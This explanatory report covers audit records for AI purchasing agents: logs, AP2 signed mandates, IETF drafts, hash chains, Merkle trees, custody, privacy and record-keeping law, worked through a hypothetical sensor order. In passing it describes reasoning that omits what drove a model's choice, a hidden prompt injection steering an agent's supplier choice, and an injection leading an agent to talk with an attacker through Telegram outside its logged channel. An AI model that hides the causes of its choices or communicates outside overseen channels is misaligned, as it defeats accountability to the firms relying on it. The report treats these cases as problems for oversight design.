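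Nian and colleagues reason that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since a program can have a security hole and still keep a complete log. The 617 findings are also not confirmed faults, and Agent Audit placed only 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. When the team scanned the personal assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automated sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those came from permissions that OpenClaw deliberately gives its plug-ins, so the rate may not apply to the six projects. The scan also didn't cover commercial purchasing systems, which may keep better records.

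In the paper's review of 11 published approaches to testing, monitoring or auditing AI systems, none covered all five conditions, and only two gave any protection against undetected changes.

Better records seem technically feasible. Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, and it also records calls it blocked or held. In tests, it stopped all 48 attacks the team had selected, wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls, and typically added a delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

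Aegis would therefore keep a record of the blocked £50,000 order, but it only partly meets the condition on responsibility. It identifies which agent made a call and in which session, but not the whole chain of requests that led to the call. For the sensor order, the record could show that the finance agent asked the bank to pay £50,000, but it might not show that the purchasing agent had told the finance agent to do so.

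### Recovering responsibility when logs are missing

Logs get lost, and people copy an agent's output into emails and reports without its metadata. In their third set of evidence, Nian and colleagues test whether an investigator can still work out which agent wrote what. Their method slightly alters the probabilities of the words each agent's model produces, which leaves a statistical pattern specific to that agent. An investigator with the keys to these patterns slides a window along the surviving text, scores each stretch for each agent's pattern, and marks where the best match changes.

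The team tested the method on groups of four to six agents, which passed work along a chain, through a central agent or down a tree. The method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The passages it marked overlapped with the true ones by 81 to 84 percent. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages, scoring 0.91 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

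The method did much worse in a test that removed all agent identifiers. It attributed 21 to 24 percent correctly, compared with 0 to 4 percent for the alternatives. Because it was wrong more than three times in four, it would not settle a dispute over £50,000.

Even with the better results, the method would help reconstruct only part of the sensor order. If the manufacturer's three-page purchasing report contained the wrong part number, the method might identify the agent that wrote that passage. It would not reveal whether the manager approved the order, because that information was never in the text, and it cannot repair an altered record. The manufacturer also has to install the method before the agents write anything, and would need the supplier's cooperation to identify text from the supplier's agent. The tests used only ordinary damage, such as missing names and shuffled passages, so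 they don't show how well the method resists someone trying to remove the pattern.

### Signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), by contrast, creates evidence of authority before the agent pays. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed document, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one specific purchase.

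If a person is present at the end, they approve and sign the closed mandates, and no open ones are needed. The sensor order would use all four documents because the manager leaves the agent to finish the deal alone.

| Document | What it states | Who signs it | What it helps prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Acceptable items, quantities and sellers | The user, or the agent's provider | What the agent had authority to buy | Whether the user meant those limits |
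| Open payment mandate | Limits such as amount, payee and payment method | The user, or the agent's provider | How much the agent could spend, and with whom | Whether the user meant those limits |
| Closed checkout mandate | One final order, with the seller's signed terms | The agent, or the user if present | Which terms the agent or user accepted | Why the agent chose this offer |
| Closed payment mandate | The amount, payee and payment method for that order | The agent, or the user if present | Authority for this payment | Whether the payment went through, which a receipt records |

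The purchasing agent first turns the manager's request into limits, for example 10,000 of a certain part number from one of three suppliers, for at most £50,000. A "trusted surface" shows these limits to the manager, checks the manager's identity and creates the signed open mandates. AP2 forbids language models in the trusted surface, so an agent's error cannot change what the manager sees there. The open mandates also include a key that identifies the purchasing agent, which prevents other agents from using them.

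After the agents agree a deal, the supplier signs the final terms. The purchasing agent then signs the closed mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of those terms, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. The supplier checks that the order fits the open checkout mandate, and the service that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandate. Ordinary code must do these checks, even if a participant uses a language model for other tasks. The supplier and its payment processor then issue receipts that record success or an error.

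The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with, requires the checkout mandate to include the seller's signed authorisation. The buyer's side therefore signs a document that already contains the seller's signature, so neither side can later change the terms unnoticed.

These documents would settle much of the dispute over the wrong sensors. The open checkout mandate lists the part numbers the agent could buy, so it can be checked if the manager denies authorising the part. If the supplier sent a different part, the signed final terms show what it promised. "About £5" would also be less of a problem, because the payment mandate must include a figure.

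When a manager asks an agent to order "the usual" sensor, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* makes the agent responsible for working out which part that means. The agent must repeat its understanding back to the user, who must confirm it. If the agent picks the wrong part and the manager confirms it without noticing, the mandate proves that the manager authorised the wrong part. The mandate doesn't preserve the original request, which could show an investigator that the agent had misread it.

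The signature may also be weaker evidence of the manager's approval than it seems, because AP2 allows an agent's provider to sign for the user in some arrangements. A manager who disputes the approval would then have to challenge the provider's account of what happened, not a signature made with the manager's own key. The dispute rules also treat the mandates as evidence of what each party saw, but the required fields don't include a copy of the screen.

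AP2 leaves out most of the negotiation, with no required fields for the pages the agent read or the offers it refused. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. If the purchasing agent hands the payment to a separate finance agent, the manufacturer needs its own record of that handover. AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the documents or how a party to a dispute can obtain them, so the supplier might delete a mandate before the manufacturer needs it.

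### A draft format for agent logs

Mandates cover authority for a purchase, while a log format can cover everything an agent does. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes such a format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document rather than a standard, published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual document, and the text says that Internet-Drafts should be cited only as "work in progress". The revised version of August 2026 expires in February 2027 unless it is updated or replaced. A competing draft on the IETF site describes a broader architecture for linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution.

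Sharif's format divides an agent's work into seven types of event, including calling a tool, making a decision, delegating a task and escalating to a human. Every entry has 12 required fields, including the agent's identity, its software version, the session, the time, the action and its outcome. Another required field holds a hash of the previous entry, so changing an entry breaks its link with the next.

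One required field records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Sharif added it in August because a log written afterwards could meet all the earlier requirements without showing that any check came before the action. If a rule stops an agent's decision or sends it to a human, the software must now record this before the action takes effect. For the £50,000 order, an entry written at 14:01 to record that the system had escalated the decision would be better evidence than one written at 14:05 to record the earlier escalation.

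Several fields needed to reconstruct the sensor order are optional, including the identity of the language model. When an agent escalates a decision, the log must record why and to whom, but the field for human intervention and a hash of the information given to that person are optional. A log could therefore meet the draft's requirements by recording that the agent asked the production manager but not what the manager answered, and no one could tell from it whether the £20,000 rule was followed.

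To protect personal data, the draft also forbids the log from storing the agent's raw inputs and outputs, so the log stores hashes instead. If someone produces a message, an investigator can use the hash to confirm that it is the original, but can't recover the text from the hash alone. A firm may keep the text in a separate system and link it to the log. Otherwise, it could prove that the purchasing agent received an offer at 13:58, but not what the offer was.

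### An agent's stated reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. The purchasing agent might write that supplier B is cheaper but cannot deliver by the end of the month, and then order from supplier A. Sharif's format has an optional field for a hash of this text. Nian and colleagues' five conditions concern actions and don't require a record of everything that happened inside the model, so they can hold without any stated reasoning.

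The agent's written reasoning can still help an investigator decide where to look. If the agent wrote that supplier B needed six weeks, the investigator can check the saved copy of B's catalogue. If the catalogue says six days, the agent probably misread it. Without the reasoning, the investigator might have to check every page the agent visited.

An agent's written reasoning may omit what determined its choice. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Newer models have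 replaced both, so these rates may not apply to agents in use in late 2026.

The research organisation METR reached a more favourable conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It made the hints harder to use, so that models had to work through several steps to benefit from them. The models' written reasoning then nearly always revealed that they had used the hint. The two results are compatible, because a model can act on a simple cue without writing about it but has more difficulty hiding a calculation that it needs to write down to complete.

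An agent's written reasoning can leave out what caused its choice of supplier. Suppose a web page contains a hidden prompt injection in favour of supplier A, and the purchasing agent chooses A but writes only about delivery dates. An investigator who relied on the reasoning would miss the cause, but with the saved page they could find the hidden text and run the same model several times with and without it. If the agent usually chose A with the text and B without it, the text probably affected the choice. This test requires the model version, the instructions and the pages from the original search, which is another reason to keep them.

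The manufacturer should therefore keep the agent's reasoning where it is available, marked as text the agent produced rather than an established explanation. Some providers supply only a summary of a model's reasoning, which the manufacturer should note in the record. The text should be what the agent wrote before it acted, since an explanation requested after the dispute began would be weaker evidence. The agent's own text should not fill the fields for checks and approvals. If the agent writes "I confirmed that the order is within budget", the auditor knows only that it wrote the sentence. Evidence of the check has to come from the software that compared the £50,000 with the limit.

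## How can records kept by different parties be joined, trusted and kept confidential?

The manufacturer, the supplier and the payment firm each hold part of the evidence about the sensor order, so none of them can reconstruct the deal alone. Each also has a reason to leave something out. If the manager's request was vague, the manufacturer may prefer that nobody reads it. The supplier will be reluctant to produce a message in which its agent invented a delivery date. The payment firm owes confidentiality to its customers and gains little from helping one of them against another.

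*Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) describes a similar but larger hypothetical dispute. A retailer's procurement agent pays a supplier $500,000, and 48 hours later the supplier claims the transaction was unauthorised. The retailer insists that its agent stayed within its mandate. A regulator asks for the complete audit trail but gets several private logs, any of which may be incomplete or altered, so it has to trust at least one of the parties it is investigating.

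### Who can demand a record

Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into three settings by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents dealing with each other.

In the first, which they call singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The handover from the purchasing agent to the finance agent belongs here, because both work for the manufacturer. The manufacturer can make them log in the same format and give each its own identity. When responsibility still gets lost, it is usually because several agents share one account or because an agent serves many employees without recording who asked for what. Reid and colleagues consider these gaps fixable with existing technology. But the firm can also order the records deleted, so a supplier has little reason to trust them. A firm may also wrongly believe that it controls every agent involved, because a supplier is using one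 without having said so.

Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, by mutual agreement or as a condition of using a platform. Software from the company Pactum already negotiates with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. A components marketplace could require members to sign their records and produce them in a dispute, and could expel those that refuse. It could enforce only the rules members accepted when they joined. If those rules covered orders and messages but not internal instructions, the marketplace couldn't demand to see what the production manager typed.

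In open environments no common rules apply, so nobody can make a supplier found on the web keep a log or even identify its agent. A court may later order the supplier to hand over its records, but that doesn't help if the supplier kept none. The manufacturer has the most leverage before the deal, when it can tell its agent to buy only from sellers that sign receipts, though how much leverage depends on how badly it needs the sensors.

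### A shared number and a known agent

The simplest way to join records is to put the same transaction number on all of them. The purchasing agent creates the number when the manager gives the instruction, and every later message includes it: the request for a quote, the offer, the order, the request to the finance agent and the payment. Each record also names the event that directly led to it, so the records can be put in causal order even if the firms' clocks differ.

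A single number is easier to arrange for a new system than for an old one, and the CAT had to rely on matching labels between brokers instead. Reid and colleagues warn of another problem, which is that a field such as "deadline" can mean different things to two organisations. If the manufacturer means the day the sensors arrive and the supplier means the day they leave the warehouse, the firms will disagree about the deadline even though their records join correctly. Shared definitions have to come from a contract or a platform's rules.

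The records must also identify each agent by a credential, a digital document in which an issuer states that a certain cryptographic key belongs to the agent and that the agent acts for a particular principal. For the purchasing agent, the credential would name the manufacturer and give an expiry date. It should also distinguish between running copies of the agent, because the manufacturer might run 20 at once and only one of them placed the order. The credential shows whom the agent works for, but not whether it had authority to spend £50,000. A signed mandate such as AP2's can show that.

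In open environments, the difficulty is finding an issuer that both sides trust. A commercial platform can vouch for the agents it hosts, but an agent running on somebody's own computer has no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the early encrypted web, before a free service called Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates to almost any website. Counting agents also doesn't show how many parties control them, so ten agents vouching for a sensor supplier might all belong to that supplier. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

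Withdrawing a credential is also hard without a central service that everyone consults, so issuers usually make credentials expire quickly. A purchasing agent that negotiates for several days then needs new ones along the way, and the record has to show which credential was valid when the agent committed to the deal.

### Hash chains

Sharif's log format already uses a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. With the common hash function SHA-256, a hash is 32 bytes long, however long the text. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing and recording agents' mandates, uses a rule of this form:

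h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃)

Here r₃ is the content of the third entry, h₂ is the hash from the second, the bars mean "joined end to end", and H is the hash function. If the third entry in the manufacturer's log contains the supplier's offer of £5.00 and somebody later changes it to £4.80, the recalculated h₃ no longer matches the value used to compute the fourth entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine, verifies its chain this way and reports the first broken link.

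But the manufacturer controls the whole chain. After changing the price, it can recalculate h₃, h₄ and every later hash almost instantly, and the new chain will pass every check. It can also remove the last few entries without breaking a link. An outsider can detect either change only by comparing the chain with an earlier hash that the manufacturer can't alter. The latest hash depends on every entry before it, so the manufacturer only needs to give that hash to somebody else at regular intervals.

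### Signatures and two-sided receipts

A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a key. The purchasing agent's software has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. It computes the hash of the order and signs the hash with the private key. The supplier checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if the order has changed by even one digit or if somebody else's key produced the signature.

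Some records that look signed can't prove in a dispute who issued them. *aiAuthZ* issues receipts as QR codes, 94 percent of which remained readable after passing through various channels, and 97 percent after screenshots and cropping. But each receipt carries a tag made with a secret key, and checking the tag requires the same key, so anyone able to verify a receipt could also have forged it. That is acceptable when a firm checks its own receipts, but such a receipt won't persuade a judge that the other side issued it.

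Both firms sign a two-sided receipt. The purchasing agent sends a signed order containing the transaction number, the part, the quantity, the price and the latest hash from the manufacturer's log. The supplier's system checks the signature and returns a signed receipt containing the hash of the order, the order's arrival time and the latest hash from the supplier's log. The purchasing agent signs that receipt and sends it back. Each firm then holds the other's signature on the same terms and a hash that depends on the other's earlier log entries, so neither can change its own earlier entries undetected.

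One firm has to sign first, however, and the other can exploit the delay. A supplier holding the manufacturer's signed order could withhold its receipt for a day and watch the price of sensors. It could then claim that the order never arrived if the price rose, or produce the order and insist on delivery if the price fell. The firms can agree that a deal exists only if both sign within, say, one minute, although the last message can still get lost. Or they can send their signatures to a marketplace that releases both together. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either commits, which would also give a human something definite to review.

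*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes confidential receipts that the receiving side attests. The supplier's receipt would be useful evidence of the sensor order because the supplier has no reason to invent an order from the manufacturer's agent at a price unfavorable to itself. The receipt is weaker evidence where its contents benefit the supplier.

### One record among a million

To prove that an entry belongs to a hash chain, a firm may have to produce every later entry as well. If the supplier had to do this, it would reveal its dealings with other customers to the manufacturer. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs.

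With eight records, the software hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two, then one, called the root. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the supplier hands over the record and three hashes: that of record 4, that of the pair 1 and 2, and that of the group from 5 to 8. The manufacturer hashes record 3, then joins the result with each of the three in turn, hashing each time. If the final hash matches the published root, record 3 was in the tree. The manufacturer learns nothing about the contents of the other seven records.

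Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof that a record is in the log. A million records is about 2²⁰, so the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. The hashes alone would take 27 × 32 = 864 bytes, so a practical format adds some data, but the proof is still small.

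Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has used Merkle trees for years. *Right to History* reports that it covers billions of certificates. Its logs also provide a second kind of proof, which shows that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's tree, unchanged. Without this proof, an operator could drop a record and publish a new root. An operator could also give the manufacturer one root and the supplier another, each matching a different history, and the firms would discover this only by comparing roots.

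### False entries and missing events

All these methods protect a record only from the moment somebody creates it. If the manufacturer's software writes "approved by the production manager, 14:01" when nobody approved anything, the chain, the signature and the Merkle tree will preserve the false statement. A signed record shows that the signer committed itself to the statement, but, as Reid and colleagues put it, does "not prove the action happened". The commitment has some value, since a firm caught in a signed lie is in a worse position than one with a muddled log. But someone who steals the signer's key can produce signatures that look as good as genuine ones.

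An outside timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time and wasn't written later, after a dispute began. But a party could still write several versions beforehand. The supplier could timestamp one record promising delivery on the 28th and another promising the 30th, and later produce whichever suited it. If the manufacturer had signed only one of them, the supplier couldn't pass off the other as the agreed version.

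Events that nobody logged are harder still. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify that its log is complete without trusting the operator, but the check can cover only entries that reached the log. Agents can also communicate outside the channel that their owners record. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which a prompt injection led an agent to accept messages from an attacker through Telegram. If the supplier's agent persuaded the purchasing agent to settle a discount that way, the official log would have no gap, because it would still contain every message sent through the official channel.

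Comparing records from different parties catches some omissions. The bank's record of a £50,000 payment implies that there was an order, and the manufacturer's £20,000 rule means that the order needed approval. According to *A2A-CaseVerify* (2026), existing systems for receipts, logs and provenance don't check whether a case file assembled from several organisations contains every record on which the others depend. A list of the records required for each type of case would make that check possible and would reveal that the approval was missing. It would not reveal a missing record of a rejected £4.80 offer, because no later record depends on it.

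### Where the IETF draft would place the records

The most detailed plan for assembling these pieces comes from Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT. Their plan, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), is the broader IETF draft that competes with Sharif's log format. It gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Three agents handled the booking, one each for the user, the agency and the airline, and the user can't tell which of them went wrong.

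Under the draft, each participant records its own part. For the sensor order, the system through which the manager gives instructions would record the request and any approval. The purchasing agent would record its actions and the authority it passed to the finance agent. The supplier's order system and the bank would record the requests they received. These recipients' records matter most for checking an agent, because they show what it actually sent rather than what it reported sending. A separate type of record covers changes in authority, so an auditor can work out the purchasing agent's spending limit at any given moment. A shared trace identifier, like the transaction number above, links all these records.

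The records then go to an auditing service, which keeps them in an audit store. Attestation provides evidence of the software and configuration that were running when each record was made. A transparency log, usually a Merkle tree, issues a receipt showing that the record existed in a certain form. Important records should enter this log before they leave their original systems, or as soon as the network allows. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the auditing service to be independent of the agent, because an agent that keeps its own records can't prove much to a third party.

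They also allow a cheaper arrangement, in which each agent has its own audit store and sends copies of its records to the other side's store over the connection they already use. The manufacturer would then hold the supplier's records from the day of the deal, but would have to trust the supplier more than it would with an independent service.

Like Sharif's format, the plan is an individual draft and not a standard, and its field names are placeholders for unfinished specifications. The draft reports no trial, so its cost and reliability are unknown. Kühlewind and Birkholz also state that the design does not solve two problems: a service refusing to record what happened, and operators in all the roles colluding. A supplier acting in bad faith could cause the first problem. The manufacturer would still have its own records and the bank's, which might be enough to show that an order went out.

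### Four possible custodians

The draft leaves open who should run the store. The main candidates differ in who controls the records and who pays for them.

| Custodian | Who can read | Who can delete | Who pays | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party | Each firm reads its own records; others need its consent or a court order | Each firm, for its own copy | Each firm | A firm loses or withholds its records, or the copies conflict |
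| The marketplace | The marketplace; members see their own deals | The marketplace | Members, through fees | The marketplace closes, favours one side, or lacks records of what happened elsewhere |
| A central repository | Its operator and authorised investigators | Its operator, within the law | Firms through a levy, or taxpayers | One breach exposes everybody; no authority covers every country |
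| A public ledger | Anyone, for whatever the ledger contains | In practice, nobody | Whoever submits an entry | Errors and personal data stay for good; hashes are useless if the originals vanish |

Leaving the records with each party is the cheapest change from current practice, and it keeps the manufacturer's price limits hidden from the supplier. Two-sided receipts make the record of the deal's terms much more trustworthy, because each firm holds a copy signed by the other. They do little to make the records of the instruction and the search more trustworthy, because only the manufacturer saw those steps.

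A marketplace sees both sides of the negotiation and can enforce a common format. But it may have an interest in the outcome. If it takes a commission on completed sales or sells sensors itself, the manufacturer has reason to worry that it can edit the records it keeps. Regularly giving members a Merkle root of the records would let them detect changes, but wouldn't preserve their access if the marketplace went bankrupt and switched off its servers.

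The CAT shows that a central repository can work, though it is expensive, where a regulator has power over every firm. No authority has such power over everything that agents buy, so a repository for one regulated industry, such as medicines, seems more feasible.

*Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* favours the public ledger. Its system would gather events from all participants into a Merkle tree and write only the root to a public blockchain, a shared database that many independent computers maintain so that no single owner can rewrite it. One root can cover a million records, so the ledger fee per record could be tiny. The system could resolve the $500,000 dispute, as the paper claims, only if the right events had entered the tree. The regulator could check whether the payment fell within the agent's mandate if the retailer had registered that mandate before the purchase. But if the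 supplier's agent never issued a record of its acceptance, the blockchain could not show that it had accepted.

For the sensor order, the most practical arrangement is probably for each firm to keep the full text of its own records and exchange signed receipts with the other, while an independent log holds only hashes. Neither firm then has to give its whole file to an outsider, and neither can change its file unnoticed. The arrangement still depends on both firms keeping the text.

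### Personal data, trade secrets and prices

A record good enough to settle a dispute contains a lot that its owners want to keep private. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, and the United Kingdom has its own version. The manager's name, the words they typed and the time they clicked "approve" are personal data, but the price of a sensor is not. Under the principle of data minimisation, a firm may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. It also may not keep that data longer than necessary, and people can ask the firm to erase it.

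That right has exceptions, including for data a firm needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. The manufacturer could therefore normally keep the approval record while a lawsuit over the sensors remained possible, which for most contracts in England means six years. After that, the reason for keeping the name has gone, but a permanent ledger can't remove it. The conflict is more serious for consumers, because the log of a personal shopping agent may show which medicines someone looked at and decided not to buy.

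Negotiation messages also contain commercial secrets. If the supplier learned that the purchasing agent could pay up to £5.40, it would have little reason to offer £5. An order for 10,000 sensors by the end of the month reveals something about the manufacturer's production plans, and a record of the supplier's discounts would interest its other customers. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so careless logging could weaken that protection as well as leak the information. Reid and colleagues report that even agents told to withhold private information routinely disclose it, for instance when they justify a decision, and that small disclosures add up over many messages.

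Shared records could also help sellers keep prices high. If five sensor suppliers could all read a common log of completed deals, each would see immediately when a rival undercut the others and could match the cut. Rivals who expect that response have less reason to cut prices. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by roughly 36 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit means of communicating. The study suggests that software can learn to avoid competition just by observing prices. It isn't evidence about audit trails, because petrol stations display their prices publicly, but a shared log would make visible many business prices that are now private.

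Hiding prices from everyone would make collusion harder to detect. Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring a whole market for synchronised price moves, which requires someone to see prices across firms. A regulator or a marketplace could do this without letting suppliers see each other's prices, but a marketplace that competes with its members would be a poor choice.

### Hashes, sealed records and deletion dates

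The usual first response to these concerns is to store hashes instead of the data itself, as Sharif's format does with an agent's inputs and outputs. *Mandato* stores only hashes of sensitive values within a record and describes this as a way to minimise data under the GDPR.

A plain hash of a predictable value hides very little. If a competitor knows the format of the record and everything in it except the unit price, and guesses that the price lies between £1.00 and £10.00, it can hash all 901 possibilities almost instantly and see which one matches. The standard remedy is to add a long, secret random number to each value before hashing, which makes guessing impractical. If the manufacturer later destroys the text and the random number, the remaining hash is practically meaningless. Whether it still counts as personal data depends on whether anyone could reasonably connect it to the person,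 so a firm that publishes hashes on a ledger it can't edit risks having published personal data it can't delete.

Even when records are well hashed, the data around them can reveal information. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that an entry in a transparency log reveals that some interaction took place at a certain time. A trace identifier shared across companies also shows roughly how large a task was and who took part in it. A competitor that could watch the manufacturer's entries might learn when it reorders and from whom. The draft suggests using different identifiers for different services, or replacing the list of earlier participants with an opaque code that only the originating firm can interpret. These measures make the records harder to join. If the manufacturer loses the key to its codes, or claims to have lost it, the supplier's part of the trail can no longer be traced back to the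 manager.

Sealed records keep the full text in the file, encrypted so that only a chosen auditor can open it. This suits trade secrets. A supplier's discounts, for example, stay hidden unless a dispute arises, and then only the neutral auditor reads them. If the software has sealed each value separately, the auditor can open the part number without seeing the price. The firms need to agree beforehand who decides what to open, or each will push to open only the parts that help it.

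Nobody can inspect a sealed record until it is opened, so the supplier could seal a blank page. For messages that both agents saw, the manufacturer's software can prevent this by checking the text and signing the same hash on the day. The supplier doesn't see the manufacturer's internal approval, so it can't check that record in the same way. If the supplier holds the key to its own record, it can refuse to open it, although the hash still proves that something was sealed. If a single auditor holds the keys to thousands of firms' records, thieves have a strong reason to target that auditor. Splitting each key so that any two of three holders must cooperate reduces both risks but takes more administration.

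The third response is to delete the contents after a set time. *aiAuthZ* can clear the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping the entries themselves, so the hash chain still passes its checks and the log stays tamper-evident. However, a cleared entry is no longer evidence of what it contained. If the manufacturer deletes negotiation messages after 90 days and the sensors start failing in the fifth month, it can prove that its agent exchanged messages with the supplier, but not what either side said about quality.

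Keeping different records for different periods would reduce that loss. The manufacturer could delete copies of web pages after a few months but keep the signed terms and the approval until the time limit for lawsuits had passed. It could suspend all deletion as soon as a dispute began. Delaying others' access to prices would also make the prices less useful for coordination, though the delay would have less effect in markets where prices rarely change. A deletion date binds only the firm that applies it, so when the manufacturer erases the manager's name from its own log, the supplier may still have that name in its copy of the signed order.

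## Which records does the law already require, and who loses when they are missing?

A firm isn't entirely free to choose when to delete its agents' records. General laws on AI, payments, securities and tax require some firms to keep some records, and so do card network contracts. As of November 2026, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had no law in force specifically about purchases by AI agents, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight payment disputes.

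| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must keep | Minimum period | Does it reach the sensor order? | Does it reach a consumer's shopping agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and professional users of "high-risk" AI systems | Logs the system generates automatically | Six months | No | No |
| EU and UK money-laundering rules | Banks and payment firms | Customer identity and transaction records | Generally five years after the customer relationship ends | The payment only | The payment only |
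| US Regulations E and Z | Banks and card issuers | Evidence that they followed the regulations | Two years | No | The payment only |
| US Bank Secrecy Act rules | Banks | Details of payment orders of $3,000 or more | Five years | Only if a US bank handles the payment | Rarely |
| Visa's rules, section 4.1.23 | Agent providers on Visa's network | Order confirmations | 120 days | Only if the agent pays with a Visa card | Yes, for Visa payments |
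| US Exchange Act Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Securities brokers | Orders, accounts and business communications | Three or six years | No | No |
| UK VAT rules | Registered businesses | Invoices and other sales and purchase records | Six years | Yes | The seller's records only |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has the most explicit logging rules of these laws. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider, the firm that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of a deployer, anyone who uses the system professionally. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, set a different period.

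Article 14 also requires human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance, but two people must confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. It has no entry for buying goods, so it doesn't cover the manufacturer's purchasing agent. If the manufacturer used the same agent to choose between job applicants, the recruitment entry would apply.

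Most pricing agents aren't high-risk either, except those that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life or health insurance. The supplier's sales agent can therefore quote for sensors without being high-risk, but a shop's agent that assessed a consumer's creditworthiness before offering instalments probably would be. Annex III doesn't list securities trading either, although a firm's trading agent has to comply with financial rules such as RTS 24.

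A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product listed in Annex I, such as a machine. The sensors might end up in such a machine, but the agent that bought them is not part of it. A consumer has no duty to keep logs even for a high-risk system, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment called the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027. Chargeflow gives the new date for AI built into Annex I products as 2 August 2028. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged.

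*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the delay doesn't cover providers' duty under Article 50 to ensure that people who interact directly with their systems can tell they are dealing with AI. If the sales agent messages only the purchasing agent, there is no person to inform, and this duty doesn't require a record of the exchange anyway.

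Even if the logging rules applied to the sensor order, the logs might not settle a dispute. Article 12 doesn't specifically require the log to contain mandates, refused offers or the other side's messages. If the sensors failed in the seventh month, both firms might already have lawfully deleted their logs.

### Payment firms and card networks

Banks' record-keeping duties mostly concern the movement of money. For a payment order of $3,000 or more, a US bank must generally keep the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, any payment instructions and the identity of the recipient's bank. It doesn't have to record whether an AI agent started the payment or what the agent's principal had told it to buy. Regulations E and Z, the US rules on consumers' electronic transfers and credit, require the bank to keep evidence that it gave the right notices and handled complaints properly, but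 not the shopper's conversation with an agent.

Card networks go further through their contracts. Visa says its rules govern its financial institution clients, which pass duties on to merchants and agent providers in their own agreements. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, says Visa's public rules have expressly covered agents since April 2026, while Mastercard's operating rules still do not mention them.

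Section 4.1.23 of Visa's rules covers agent platforms, according to Chargeflow's summary of the 24 October 2026 edition. Before an agent provider stores a card credential or acts on instructions, it must get the cardholder's consent and verify their identity. The instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria that the cardholder has set. Consent to repeated purchases lasts until it expires or the cardholder changes or cancels it. The provider must also keep the order confirmation available for at least 120 days after the transaction is processed. Visa omits some security and competitive details from the edition it publishes.

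Visa's technical documentation also requires a record that could help in a dispute over identity. When a cardholder proves who they are through a separate channel, such as their bank's app or a phone call, the agent's software must keep a record of the attempt and be able to link it to the right card token. The documentation sets no minimum period for keeping that record.

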